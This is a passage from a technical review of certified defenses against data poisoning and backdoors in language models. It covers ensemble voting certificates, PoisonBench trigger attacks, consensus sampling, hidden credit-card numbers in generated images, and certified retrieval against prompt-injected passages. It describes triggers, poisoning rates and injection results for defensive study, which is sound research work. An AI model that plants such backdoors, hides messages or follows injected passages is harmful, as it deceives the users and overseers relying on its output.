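Suppose 18 of 20 copies vote for a safe token, two vote for another, and none vote for the harmful one. An attacker who controls nine copies can tie the harmful token with the safe one at nine votes each, but only if all nine would otherwise vote for the safe token. This is true of 29% of the possible groups of nine. On another prompt, a different two copies may vote for something other than the safe token, and the attacker has to use the same nine copies for both prompts.

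For Qwen1.5-4B and a budget of nine, only 38.6% of first tokens have an individual certificate. The collective certificate guarantees that 92.6% stay safe, so an attacker can break at most about seven prompts in 100 at the same time. The attacker can choose which prompts to target, so someone who cares about a particular prompt has to rely on its individual certificate, if it has one.

The experiments applied this certificate to batches of 100 test points. A conversation differs from a batch because changing the first answer also changes the text that the copies receive with the second question. To certify a conversation, the defender would have to write the harmful first answer into the second prompt in advance, as in the validity test for a single sentence.

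### Errors in the printed optimisation problem

The optimisation problem in the paper's first version, from February 2026, contradicts its own proof in two places:

- **The objective.** The program finds the largest share of prompts that an attacker can break, but the theorem treats this as the share that stays safe. If an attacker could break seven prompts in 100, the theorem would promise that seven are safe, when the right number is 93. Chen and colleagues, whose certificate Ghitu and Wicker adapted, subtract the number of changed predictions from the size of the test set.
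- **Which copies the attacker can use.** The proof says that copies already voting for the harmful token are of no further use to the attacker. The printed condition excludes all the other copies instead. If no copy votes for the harmful token at the start, the program finds that no attack can succeed at any budget.

The published percentages fall as the budget grows, as they should, so the code probably doesn't contain the reversed objective. Ghitu and Wicker don't appear to have issued a correction.

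Two problems remain after these repairs. The version for stability considers only the original runner-up as a possible new winner. Suppose the copies vote 8, 7 and 5 for A, B and C, and the attacker controls four of B's voters. The program treats those four as useless to the attacker, but switching them to C makes C win with nine votes. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by checking every rival.

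The validity version reuses the formula that is missing a multiplication. This error is safe for a single prompt, but it can make the collective program overstate the protection. If 200 copies split 60, 60, 40 and 40, the program requires 45 changes to make the harmful token win, but 41 are enough. With 20 copies, the error is small.

The stability results also look odd for Gemma2-2B at a budget of nine, where the collective certificate covers 9.4% of first tokens and the individual certificates cover 9.6%. A collective certificate can't cover fewer tokens than the individual ones on the same votes, so either the two figures come from different prompts or random draws, or one of them is wrong. The collective results therefore deserve less confidence than the individual ones.

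### A real attack on 10% of the data

Ghitu and Wicker also tried an attack from *PoisonBench*. The attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to some prompts and rewrites the better reply so that it mentions a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack's success is how much more often the model mentions the subject when the trigger is present than a model trained on clean data does.

They poisoned about 10% of the preference data and compared a single model with the ensemble of 20. At a temperature of 0.8, the success rates were as follows, with the single model's first:

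| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 48.9% → 5.7% | 47.0% → 1.9% | 37.1% → 3.0% | 15.7% → 0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.3% → 1.1% | 5.9% → 1.6% | 8.4% → 0.9% | 3.3% → 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 31.1% → 1.9% | 32.3% → 1.5% | 11.9% → 0.2% | 40.5% → 2.9% |

The certificates can't explain this improvement. Ten percent of the data is more than 14,000 pairs, so each of the 20 shards contained over 700 poisoned pairs and the attacker could influence every copy.

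The improvement may be partly because the copies had less training, with 250 steps each against 5,000 for the single model. The learning rate also rose gradually from zero over the first 100 steps, which is 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each copy's. A model that barely changes during fine-tuning learns little of the backdoor. Testing one copy alone would show how much of the improvement comes from voting, but the paper doesn't include that test.

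Voting also suppresses any word that only a minority of copies produce, whether or not an attacker planted it. If each copy had a 30% chance of writing "Tesla" at a given point in a reply, a majority vote would rarely select it. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect and reduced the attack's success on the single OLMo-1B model from 48.9% to 34.2%.

The trigger was also fairly weak. When Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data for Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 percentage points, while the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode" raised them by 93.6. Ghitu and Wicker didn't test the ensemble with stronger triggers. A larger model isn't reliably safer either. Among the 22 models in *PoisonBench*, the average attack success rate ranged from 0.7% to 81.9%, and larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

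The attacks that voting resisted here are very different from those that the certificates cover. Fu and colleagues fitted a curve relating the share of poisoned data to how often a model mentions the subject. By their curve for Llama-3-8B, poisoning 0.006% of the data would make the model mention "Tesla" only about 1% more often than its already tiny starting rate. The certificates would still be useful against a much more efficient attack.

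### Is supervised fine-tuning safer than preference training?

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates don't support their general conclusion that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference training with DPO, because the experiments differed in more than the training method. The supervised models chose among 150 tools, while the preference-trained models wrote open-ended replies, where many first words are acceptable. The supervised ensemble also had 500 copies, compared with 20 in the DPO ensemble, and started from a different model. A fair test would train the same model both ways on the same task, with the same number of shards.

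No independent replication of any of the three experiments seems to have appeared in 2026. Other work on poisoned text generators still relies on detection. For example, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) identifies poisoned summarisation models by making small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, since poisoned models are two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones. This method requires no ensemble, but it gives no proof against an attacker who trains a model to be less sensitive.

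### Bounding the training run

No one appears to have applied certificates that bound the training process itself to models that generate text. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on how far poisoning can move a model's parameters, and they name energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving as applications. In later work on Abstract Gradient Training, Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining such limits with voting, which could raise the ensemble's certified radius without adding shards.

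Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts each poisoned example, as a malicious user might when a chatbot keeps learning from feedback. They can bound the damage for estimates of an average and for linear classifiers. Their result closest to a chatbot is for a linear model that predicts how helpful or correct people will find a reply, using features from BERT, a small pretrained language model. They leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

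## Can models combine probabilities instead of voting on words?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but a vote uses only the token each model chose. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability that a model would write a whole answer. Two models may almost never write the same paragraph, yet assign similar probabilities to a given paragraph. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses these probabilities to decide whether to release an answer. Its guarantee limits the probability of a harmful answer but doesn't ensure that the answer stays the same.

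### The copyright guarantee

The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). A model that was not trained on a novel is extremely unlikely to write a page of it. If a second model is at most twice as likely as the first to write any given text, it is also extremely unlikely to copy the page. Vyas and colleagues call this kind of limit near access-freeness.

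To limit copying, a developer splits the data into two shards so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each shard. For every possible answer, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then divides these values by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one. The combined model's probability for any answer is then at most 1/Z times the probability under either model. Since one of the two models never saw a given work, the combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely to copy that work as that model is.

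Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised text half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. The lower probability for each memorised text is zero, so the combined model never writes either. Z is 0.5, so the probability of every other answer doubles. If a work appears in up to m training examples, the same argument works with m + 1 shards, because at least one shard doesn't contain it.

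The guarantee is weak when Z is tiny. Suppose one model always answers a prompt with a memorised text, while the other spreads its probability evenly over all possible texts. The memorised text is the only one with any probability under both models, so the combined model always outputs it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that, with some training methods, the copyright algorithm can reproduce a work word for word even if the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

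### Accept, reject or abstain

Consensus sampling avoids this failure by abstaining when the models have too little in common. It uses k models (k is not the poisoning budget here) and assumes that an unknown subset of at least s of them is safe.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability of that answer under each of the k models.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
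4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Take five models and s = 3, and suppose an attacker has poisoned models 4 and 5:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average of lowest three | Average of all five | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Harmful answer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.20006 | 0.05% |

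The poisoned models write the harmful answer half the time, so it comes up in 20% of rounds. But the system accepts it so rarely that a round returns it with probability 0.0001, the same as if all five models were clean.

The general proof follows the same steps:

- A round proposes an answer y with a probability equal to the average of all k values. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s lowest values. Call it g(y).
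- Choose any s of the models. Their average probability for y is at least g(y), because g(y) uses the lowest values.
- Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and let a model's risk be its probability of writing something in U. Adding up g(y) over all answers in U shows that one round returns an unsafe answer with a probability no greater than the average risk of the chosen s models.
- There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average. This is true for any choice of s models, including the s safest.

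With k = 5, s = 3 and R = 10, if the three clean models each have a risk of 0.0001, the system's risk is at most 0.001, whatever the other two models do.

Nobody has to define U, because the algorithm never checks whether an answer belongs to it. The inequality holds for each answer separately, so it holds for any set of answers. This bound covers every wording of a harmful sentence at once, whereas Ghitu and Wicker's validity certificates cover one exact sentence at a time. It also covers harm that no inspection would reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an image. To calculate the bound, the defender must still estimate how often clean models cause harm.

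Kalai and colleagues also compare the attacker to someone who can release one of R answers written by the clean models, or release none. Controlling the other k − s models gives the attacker no more influence than that. With R = 10, the attacker has 11 options, so the choice can add at most about 3.5 bits of information to the output.

### Overlap and abstention

The probability that a round accepts an answer is the sum of g(y) over all possible answers. Kalai and colleagues also call this sum Z, and with s = 1 and two models it is the same quantity as in the copyright method. The system abstains when all R rounds reject, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. If Z = 0.3 and R = 10, this is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%.

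Doubling the number of rounds to 20 would cut abstentions to 0.08% and double the bound on the risk to 0.002. But for any number of rounds, the risk also can't exceed the clean risk divided by Z, which is about 0.00033 here. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower worst-case risk at the same rate of abstention.

Attackers can make the system abstain more often. If two of five models are poisoned, they can put all their probability on nonsense. The three lowest values for any normal answer are then zero, zero and the lowest clean value. Z falls to a third of the clean models' overlap, which is the sum over all answers of the lowest probability any of the three gives it. Keeping Z at 0.3 would require a clean overlap of 0.9. If at least half the models are poisoned and s is set low enough to allow for that, the attacker can make the system abstain every time, although the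 bound on risk still holds.

Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long answers. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate parts of a web-text dataset and measured the bound token by token. It averaged 0.228 bits, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.85 for one token. If every token were like this, the overlap for a 100-token answer could be as low as one in 7 million, and consensus sampling would abstain almost every time. Even that overlap would be enough to prevent copying, because a model that never saw a particular 100-token passage has far less than a one-in-7-million chance of writing it.

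The overlap may shrink more slowly in practice. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue an answer in the style in which it began, so small stylistic differences between models don't necessarily add up. Short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, should also overlap more. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could give short hints to a small trusted model, which would write the answer.

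They also propose multiplying the chance of accepting an answer by a fixed factor, with the resulting chance capped at 100%. This weakens the bound by the same factor. Making up for an overlap of one in 7 million would therefore weaken the bound so much that it would be useful only if the clean models almost never cause harm.

### From poisoned models to poisoned examples

Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. They don't say how many training examples that would take, but Deep Partition Aggregation gives a minimum. If each model trains on its own shard of the data, adding or removing k − s examples changes at most k − s models. At least s models are then identical to those clean training would have produced, and the bound applies to them.

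No one appears to have published this combined certificate, but it follows from the two proofs. Five shards with s = 3 would give a poisoning budget of two. A budget of 250 documents with a clean majority would require at least 501 shards. The bound also covers prompts with a backdoor trigger, provided that clean models rarely respond harmfully to the trigger. The defender can't easily check that condition, because they don't know which models are clean.

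The defender could also train one model per data supplier. Narang and colleagues argue that a budget counted in examples doesn't suit an attacker who controls everything a supplier provides. With five suppliers and s = 3, the bound would hold even if two of them supplied only poisoned data.

In *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already used a version of the copyright method against poisoning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to respond to 300 questions and phrases with insults, then combined it with the clean 7B model by taking a weighted geometric average of the two models' token probabilities. The table shows how closely the output matched the planted insults, and the accuracy on two ordinary tests, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and LogiQA (logic questions).

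| Weight of the poisoned model | Match with the insults | LAMBADA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 76.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.6 | 43.5 | 77.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 76.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 76.2% | 30.7% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 74.9% | 27.0% |

At a weight of 0.2, the insults had almost disappeared, but so had most of the larger model's advantage on LogiQA. The method also requires a model that the developer knows to be clean. Geometric averaging gives weaker protection than taking the lower probability, because it limits the difference from the clean model only on average. Narang and colleagues show that it also preserves part of any increase in a token's probability. If poison makes a token 100 times as likely in one of two equally weighted models, the token becomes at least ten times as likely in the combination.

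### Hidden messages in images

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, all using Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token. Two sources were ordinary, while the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. The number was not visible, but a decoder recovered it from all 150 altered images.

Picking a source at random would return an altered image a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no altered images across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

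This was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and half of all rounds should end in acceptance. The third source gave all its probability to its own image, which made that image easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

### Tests on text

Narang and colleagues used consensus sampling as a comparison method for models fine-tuned on poisoned or harmful text. In one test, they trained one model to start every reply with "Eagle:" and another to start every reply with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 rounds for each. The theory predicts this because neither model was likely to write an answer that began with the other's word.

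In another test, four models learned to classify short requests and give medical advice, but between one and three of them had learned bad advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, consensus sampling returned about 90% of the short, structured classifications but almost no medical answers.

The table compares it with two methods that combine probabilities one token at a time. Both answered all 80 medical requests. One uses the lowest probability that any model gives each token. The other starts from the original model's probabilities and changes them only where all four fine-tuned models changed them in the same direction.

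| Models trained on bad advice | Medical answers returned by consensus sampling | Bad answers among them | Bad answers, lowest probability | Bad answers, shared changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 2 of 80 | 0 | 8 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 of 80 | 0 | 13 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 80 | 0 | 13 of 80 | 3 of 80 |

Working token by token avoids abstention but weakens the guarantee, because the method has to rescale the probabilities at every token. If the overlap is 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the lowest-probability method can be up to 38,000 times as likely as a clean model to write a given answer.

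Raising s helped much more. With one bad model out of four and s = 3, consensus sampling returned 78 of 80 medical answers, and only one was bad. At this setting, an answer has a two-thirds chance of acceptance if two models give it equal probability and the other two give it none. However, the three good models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so models trained on separate shards would probably overlap less.

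In a further experiment, closer to sharding, Narang and colleagues trained five models on separate shards of data containing bad medical advice and a sixth on good advice. With s = 1, consensus sampling returned 89 of 320 medical answers, two of them bad.

### Returning an answer every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, the system shortlists up to s of the rejected answers, choosing those with the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the largest total.

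The risk is then at most

R × (average clean risk) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that this fallback returns an unsafe answer. In the example with Z = 0.3, the bound rises from 0.001 to as much as 0.029. The paper treats the added term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But if the overlap is one in 7 million, ten rounds almost always fail, and the bound is no better than ρ.

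The fallback can also favour poisoned answers. An attacker who controls k − s models can make them all assign a very high probability to the same harmful answer. In the earlier table, the two highest probabilities for the harmful answer add up to 1, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary answer, so the harmful answer would win if it reached the shortlist.

The paper's experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering probabilities taken from real ones. They counted how often the answer came from a safe model, whatever it said. Subtracting these answers and the abstentions from the total gives the share from unsafe models:

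| Unsafe models | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Fewer than half | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Working together | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Working together | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version returned far more answers from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. It suits tasks where a missing answer is worse than an occasional bad one.

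A variant of consensus sampling learns from feedback. If someone later judges an answer unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar prompts. In the simulations, that model was unsafe in about 90% of cases. But this variant depends on someone recognising harm, which the ordinary version does not.

### Repeated prompts and shared flaws

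The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk builds up with use. At 0.001 per prompt, a thousand prompts could produce one harmful answer on average. Hidden information can also leak gradually. With R = 10, the 67 bits of the credit card number could fit into about 20 answers. Similarly, Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the copyright guarantee and still reveal its training data a few bits at a time in response to a fixed series of prompts.

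Consensus sampling also can't remove a flaw that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many different models. A backdoor that all the models inherited from a shared pretrained model would be as hard to stop as those jailbreaks. If all k models gave the harmful answer the same high probability, the system would accept it the first time any of them generated it.

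## Can answers be certified when the poison is in retrieved documents?

Many chatbots and search engines answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches a collection, such as a company's files or the whole web, for the passages that best match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them.

An attacker can change an answer without touching the training data. A false web page takes effect as soon as the retriever finds it, affects only the questions for which the retriever picks it, and stops working once someone deletes it. A passage can also contain instructions to the model (prompt injection). In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) put one such passage among ten, and Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions about current events.

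The poisoning budget here is the number of corrupted passages among those retrieved. The certificate doesn't limit how many pages the attacker publishes, so it relies on the retriever to keep most of them out. Five similar fake pages could fill five of the ten retrieval slots. *SMSR* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's stored memory, where the attacker controls a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve.

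### Reading each passage alone

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG applies partition and aggregation to the retrieved passages. The same model answers from each passage separately, so a corrupted passage affects only one answer. Unlike voting among copies fine-tuned on separate shards, this doesn't require training extra models.

For multiple-choice questions, each passage's answer counts as a vote. An attacker who injects one passage into a list of ten pushes out the lowest-ranked passage and leaves the other nine unchanged, so the defender counts only those nine votes when certifying an answer. The injected passage can add a vote for the runner-up but can't take one from the winner, so a lead of two votes is enough. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 81% of multiple-choice questions about current events correctly, and Xiang and colleagues certified 71% of its answers as correct under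 any such attack. If the attacker can instead rewrite any one of the ten passages, the winner may also lose a vote, and the certified share falls to 59%.

### Counting keywords

Because free-text answers rarely match word for word, RobustRAG's first method for them counts keywords instead of whole answers:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
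2. A program extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer. A keyword counts once per answer, however often it appears.
3. The program keeps every keyword whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is three or 20% of the number of answers other than "I don't know", whichever is lower.
4. The model answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, in alphabetical order.

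Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1928 Summer Olympics, the threshold is fixed at three, and the attacker injects one passage. The nine clean passages give these counts:

| Keyword | Clean answers that contain it | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 6 | Always kept |
| Netherlands | 3 | Always kept |
| St. Moritz | 2 | Kept if the attacker adds it |
| Paris | 1 | Never kept |
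| Berlin | 0 | Never kept |

The attacker can't get "Berlin" onto the list, but can add "St. Moritz", which hosted the Winter Games that year. The defender runs step 4 on both possible lists and certifies "Amsterdam" only if the model gives that answer each time.

Each undecided keyword doubles the number of lists to check, so Xiang and colleagues treat a question as uncertified when it has more than about 15 undecided keywords.

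The printed procedure considers only words that appear in clean answers, which is safe only if the threshold is higher than the number of corrupted passages. If only four clean passages produce an answer, one corrupted passage makes five, and the threshold drops to 20% of five, which is one, so the attacker can add any word. A correct program has to treat such questions as uncertified, but the printed procedure omits this check.

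### Adding up probabilities

Keywords lose much of the information in a long answer, so RobustRAG's second method works one token at a time. It calculates the model's next-token probabilities from each passage separately and adds them up. If the top token's total exceeds the second's by more than a threshold η, that token comes next. Otherwise, the model picks the token it would have chosen without any documents, whereas consensus sampling would abstain.

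A corrupted passage can add at most one to a token's total. Let c be the number of corrupted passages and L the top token's lead when the program counts only the clean ones. There are four cases:

- If L is more than η + c, the top token always wins.
- If L is more than the difference between η and c but no more than η + c, the next token is either the top token or the one chosen without documents.
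- If L is positive and no more than η − c, the model always uses the token chosen without documents.
- In any other case, the attacker may be able to force a token of their choice, and the certificate fails.

With η = 4 and one corrupted passage, a lead of more than 5 determines the token, a lead between 3 and 5 leaves two possible tokens, and with a smaller lead the documents do not affect the token. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to zero, so the certificate fails whenever the lead is one or less.

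When two tokens are possible, the calculation follows both, much as COPA's search follows every route an attacker could cause. The calculation ends with a list of complete answers.

### The lowest score on the list

With either method, the list includes every answer that an attacker within the budget could cause. The defender scores them all, and the lowest score is the guaranteed minimum, even if an attack changes the answer.

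A short answer scores 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The long answers were biographies, which GPT-3.5 scored from 0 to 100 against a reference that GPT-4 wrote from the person's Wikipedia page. The guarantee for biographies therefore covers GPT-3.5's score, and a biography with one damaging false sentence might still score well.

The calculation needs a reference answer and passages known to be clean. It can show how well a system would withstand attacks on a set of test questions, but it can't certify the answer to a user's question, because the defender has neither.

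The table shows results for ten retrieved passages and one injected passage. Each short-answer test had 100 questions, and the biography test had 50 biographies. RealtimeQA is about current events, and Natural Questions consists of real search queries. The biography results for the probability method use η = 4.

| Test | Model | No documents | Keywords, clean | Keywords, certified | Probabilities, clean | Probabilities, certified |
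|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Mistral-7B | 8% | 71% | 38% | 62% | 37% |
| RealtimeQA | Llama-2-7B | 2% | 64% | 34% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 30% | 61% | 26% | 62% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 56% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies | Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Biographies | Llama-2-7B | 19.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

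A model that ignores documents gets the same score however many of them an attacker corrupts, so the scores in the "no documents" column are also guaranteed. RobustRAG's certified scores are far better than these on RealtimeQA, where the model needs recent information, but slightly worse for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions and biographies. In those two cases, the reason to use retrieval is that it scores higher when nobody attacks.

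Without an attack, ordinary RAG scored 78.4 on Mistral-7B's biographies. Lowering η to 1 brought RobustRAG closer to this, at 71.2. The floor at that setting, 45.6, is an estimate because Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 possible answers, which may not have included the worst one.

The model can also read passages in small groups, which involves the same tradeoff as the number of shards. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, groups of three closed the probability method's accuracy gap of seven percentage points with ordinary RAG, but fewer answers were certified. The certified share also falls as more passages are corrupted, reaching zero at five of the ten.

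RobustRAG kept the success rate of two known attacks, each using one passage in ten, at or below 15%. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports weaker protection from a simpler defense, which groups the separate answers by similarity and takes a majority vote. This defense reduced the success rate of the paper's own attack from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten.

### Choosing passages instead of combining answers

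Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG's keyword method did poorly on long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it scored 61.2 on biographies, compared with 81 for ordinary RAG. ReliabilityRAG uses the answers generated from each passage separately only to decide which passages to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring highly ranked passages to break ties. The language model then reads those passages together. This method scored 80.1 without an attack and 77.9 with a prompt injection in the top-ranked passage.

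The proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages. If the contradiction checker's error rates are low enough, the probability that a corrupted passage gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. But the attacker writes the text the checker judges, so a low error rate is a strong assumption. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants a particular answer has to contradict the clean passages. An attacker who only wants to add a link to an otherwise correct answer may not need to contradict them.

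*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each retrieved passage changes the internal state of a separate model and discards the outliers. It proves that the remaining passages are clean if corrupted passages are in the minority and affect that model differently enough from clean ones. A defender who doesn't know which passages are corrupted can't check the second condition. The proof also doesn't cover what the answering model writes.

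Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that RobustRAG needs many passages that each answer the question alone, and must run the model separately on each one. They apply partition and aggregation to the retriever instead. Their method splits each document into fragments, averages the numerical representations (embeddings) of different combinations of fragments, and retrieves the documents that most often rank near the top. This takes less computation, but they note that the usual voting guarantee holds only if the retriever returns a single document, a restriction that makes the system much less useful.

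### What PRA-RAG proves

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, combine the passages' embeddings before the model writes anything. With eight retrieved passages, the method works as follows:

1. List all 56 possible groups of three passages, and join the three embeddings in each group into one long vector.
2. Find the group whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the 56 vectors. The distance between two vectors is the angle between them.
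3. Average the embeddings of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and give the result to the language model in place of the text.

The certificate holds only if most groups are clean. With one poisoned passage among the eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the certificate covers just one poisoned passage. This appears in the experiments as a poisoning rate of 20%, because 20% of eight passages is 1.6, which is rounded down to one.

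The proof adapts Kumar and Goldstein's *Center Smoothing*. One poisoned passage can change 21 groups. The defender therefore widens the ball around the chosen group until it contains 50 of the 56 vectors, so that at least 29 are still inside after an attack. The ball chosen after the attack also contains at least 29, so the two balls share a vector, which limits how far apart their centres can be. Under Tan and colleagues' approximation, the angle between the centres is at most three times the radius of the wider ball.

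This bound applies to the vector for the chosen group, not to the final text, and a small change in the vector could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The published bounds are also large. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average bound under one attack was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees). For Vicuna-7B, the average reached 2.22 radians (about 127 degrees) under a different attack. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so these bounds allow the representation to change almost completely.

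Tan and colleagues write that their method works even if clean and poisoned passages are very close together. But the argument in their appendix that the method picks a clean group assumes that every group containing a poisoned passage lies outside the cluster of clean groups.

The evidence that PRA-RAG protects answers therefore comes from experiments. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9% against RobustRAG, with similar accuracy under attack (62% and 66%, respectively). On HotpotQA, where many questions need facts from two passages, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG, but PRA-RAG's accuracy was only 37%, compared with RobustRAG's 56%.

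### Questions that need several passages

None of these methods can help if most of the useful passages are corrupted. If only one page on the web has the right answer, a single fake page is enough to cancel it out.

RobustRAG also works less well when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose a user asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. One passage names the architect as Jørn Utzon, and another says Utzon was born in Copenhagen. A model that reads the passages separately may not be able to answer from either. On HotpotQA, Quan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points when there was no attack, depending on the model. Tan and colleagues measured an 11-point loss with Vicuna-7B but none with Mistral-7B.

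Reading passages in groups helps only if the right ones are in the same group, and the retriever may not find them all. The question about the opera house doesn't mention Utzon, so a page about Utzon's childhood may rank low. In one test reported in *DeFT-RAG* (2026), ordinary retrieval found all the necessary passages for only 7% of the questions that required three facts.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. As with a policy's successive actions, a certificate for Utzon's birthplace would then apply only if the attacker can't change the architect's name in the first step. The attacker may also be able to insert a corrupted passage into each search. No one appears to have published a certificate for such a chain, and *ShieldRAG* (2026), an empirical defense, leaves longer chains of evidence to future work.

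## What would a meaningful guarantee for open-ended text be?

Suppose a sports shop fine-tunes an assistant on customer conversations, and an attacker poisons some of them so that the assistant favours a shoe brand called Velto. The assistant's advice remains sensible and harmless, but it recommends Velto more often than it would if trained on clean data.

This kind of poisoning is realistic. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. With Reagan as the target, the attack worked in 96% of tests on one 14-billion-parameter model, while a copy trained on clean data never showed the preference. Rewording every answer with another model did not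 reliably stop the attack.

No single phrase identifies a model's preference for the attacker's choice. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures this preference by whether the model assigns a higher probability to a text favouring that choice than to the same text with the names of the two options swapped. The texts give various reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort.

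Clean training does not produce a neutral assistant either. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) questioned 102 models about 42 types of product. The models mostly chose Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three open training pipelines, preference training made models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to pick the widely recommended brand over the best-known one. Yet a search for shopping advice in 260,000 preference pairs found only three in which the preferred answer named a widely recommended brand. A poisoning certificate compares the assistant with one trained on clean data, so it would also protect preferences that come from clean training, such as the one for Brooks.

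Five kinds of guarantee could apply to the shop's assistant:

| Guarantee | Proof | Strength | Match with the harm | Many questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text stays identical | Yes, by vote | Weak after the first few tokens | Covers the harm, but also forbids harmless changes | Holds for all certified answers at once |
| A listed phrase never appears | Yes, by vote | Often strong for one phrase | Poor, because praise for Velto can take other forms | Each question and phrase needs its own votes |
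| Unsafe answers have a limited probability | Yes, if enough models are clean | Strong only for harms that clean models almost never cause | Partial, because no single recommendation is unsafe | Expected harm grows with use |
| A quality score stays above a floor | Yes, for test questions with known answers | Depends on the scorer | Poor, because advice to buy Velto can score well | Does not cover new questions |
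| A brand name, tool or amount stays the same | Yes, by vote | The strongest so far | Good for purchases, but leaves out the conversation | Holds for all certified requests at once |

### For and against identical text

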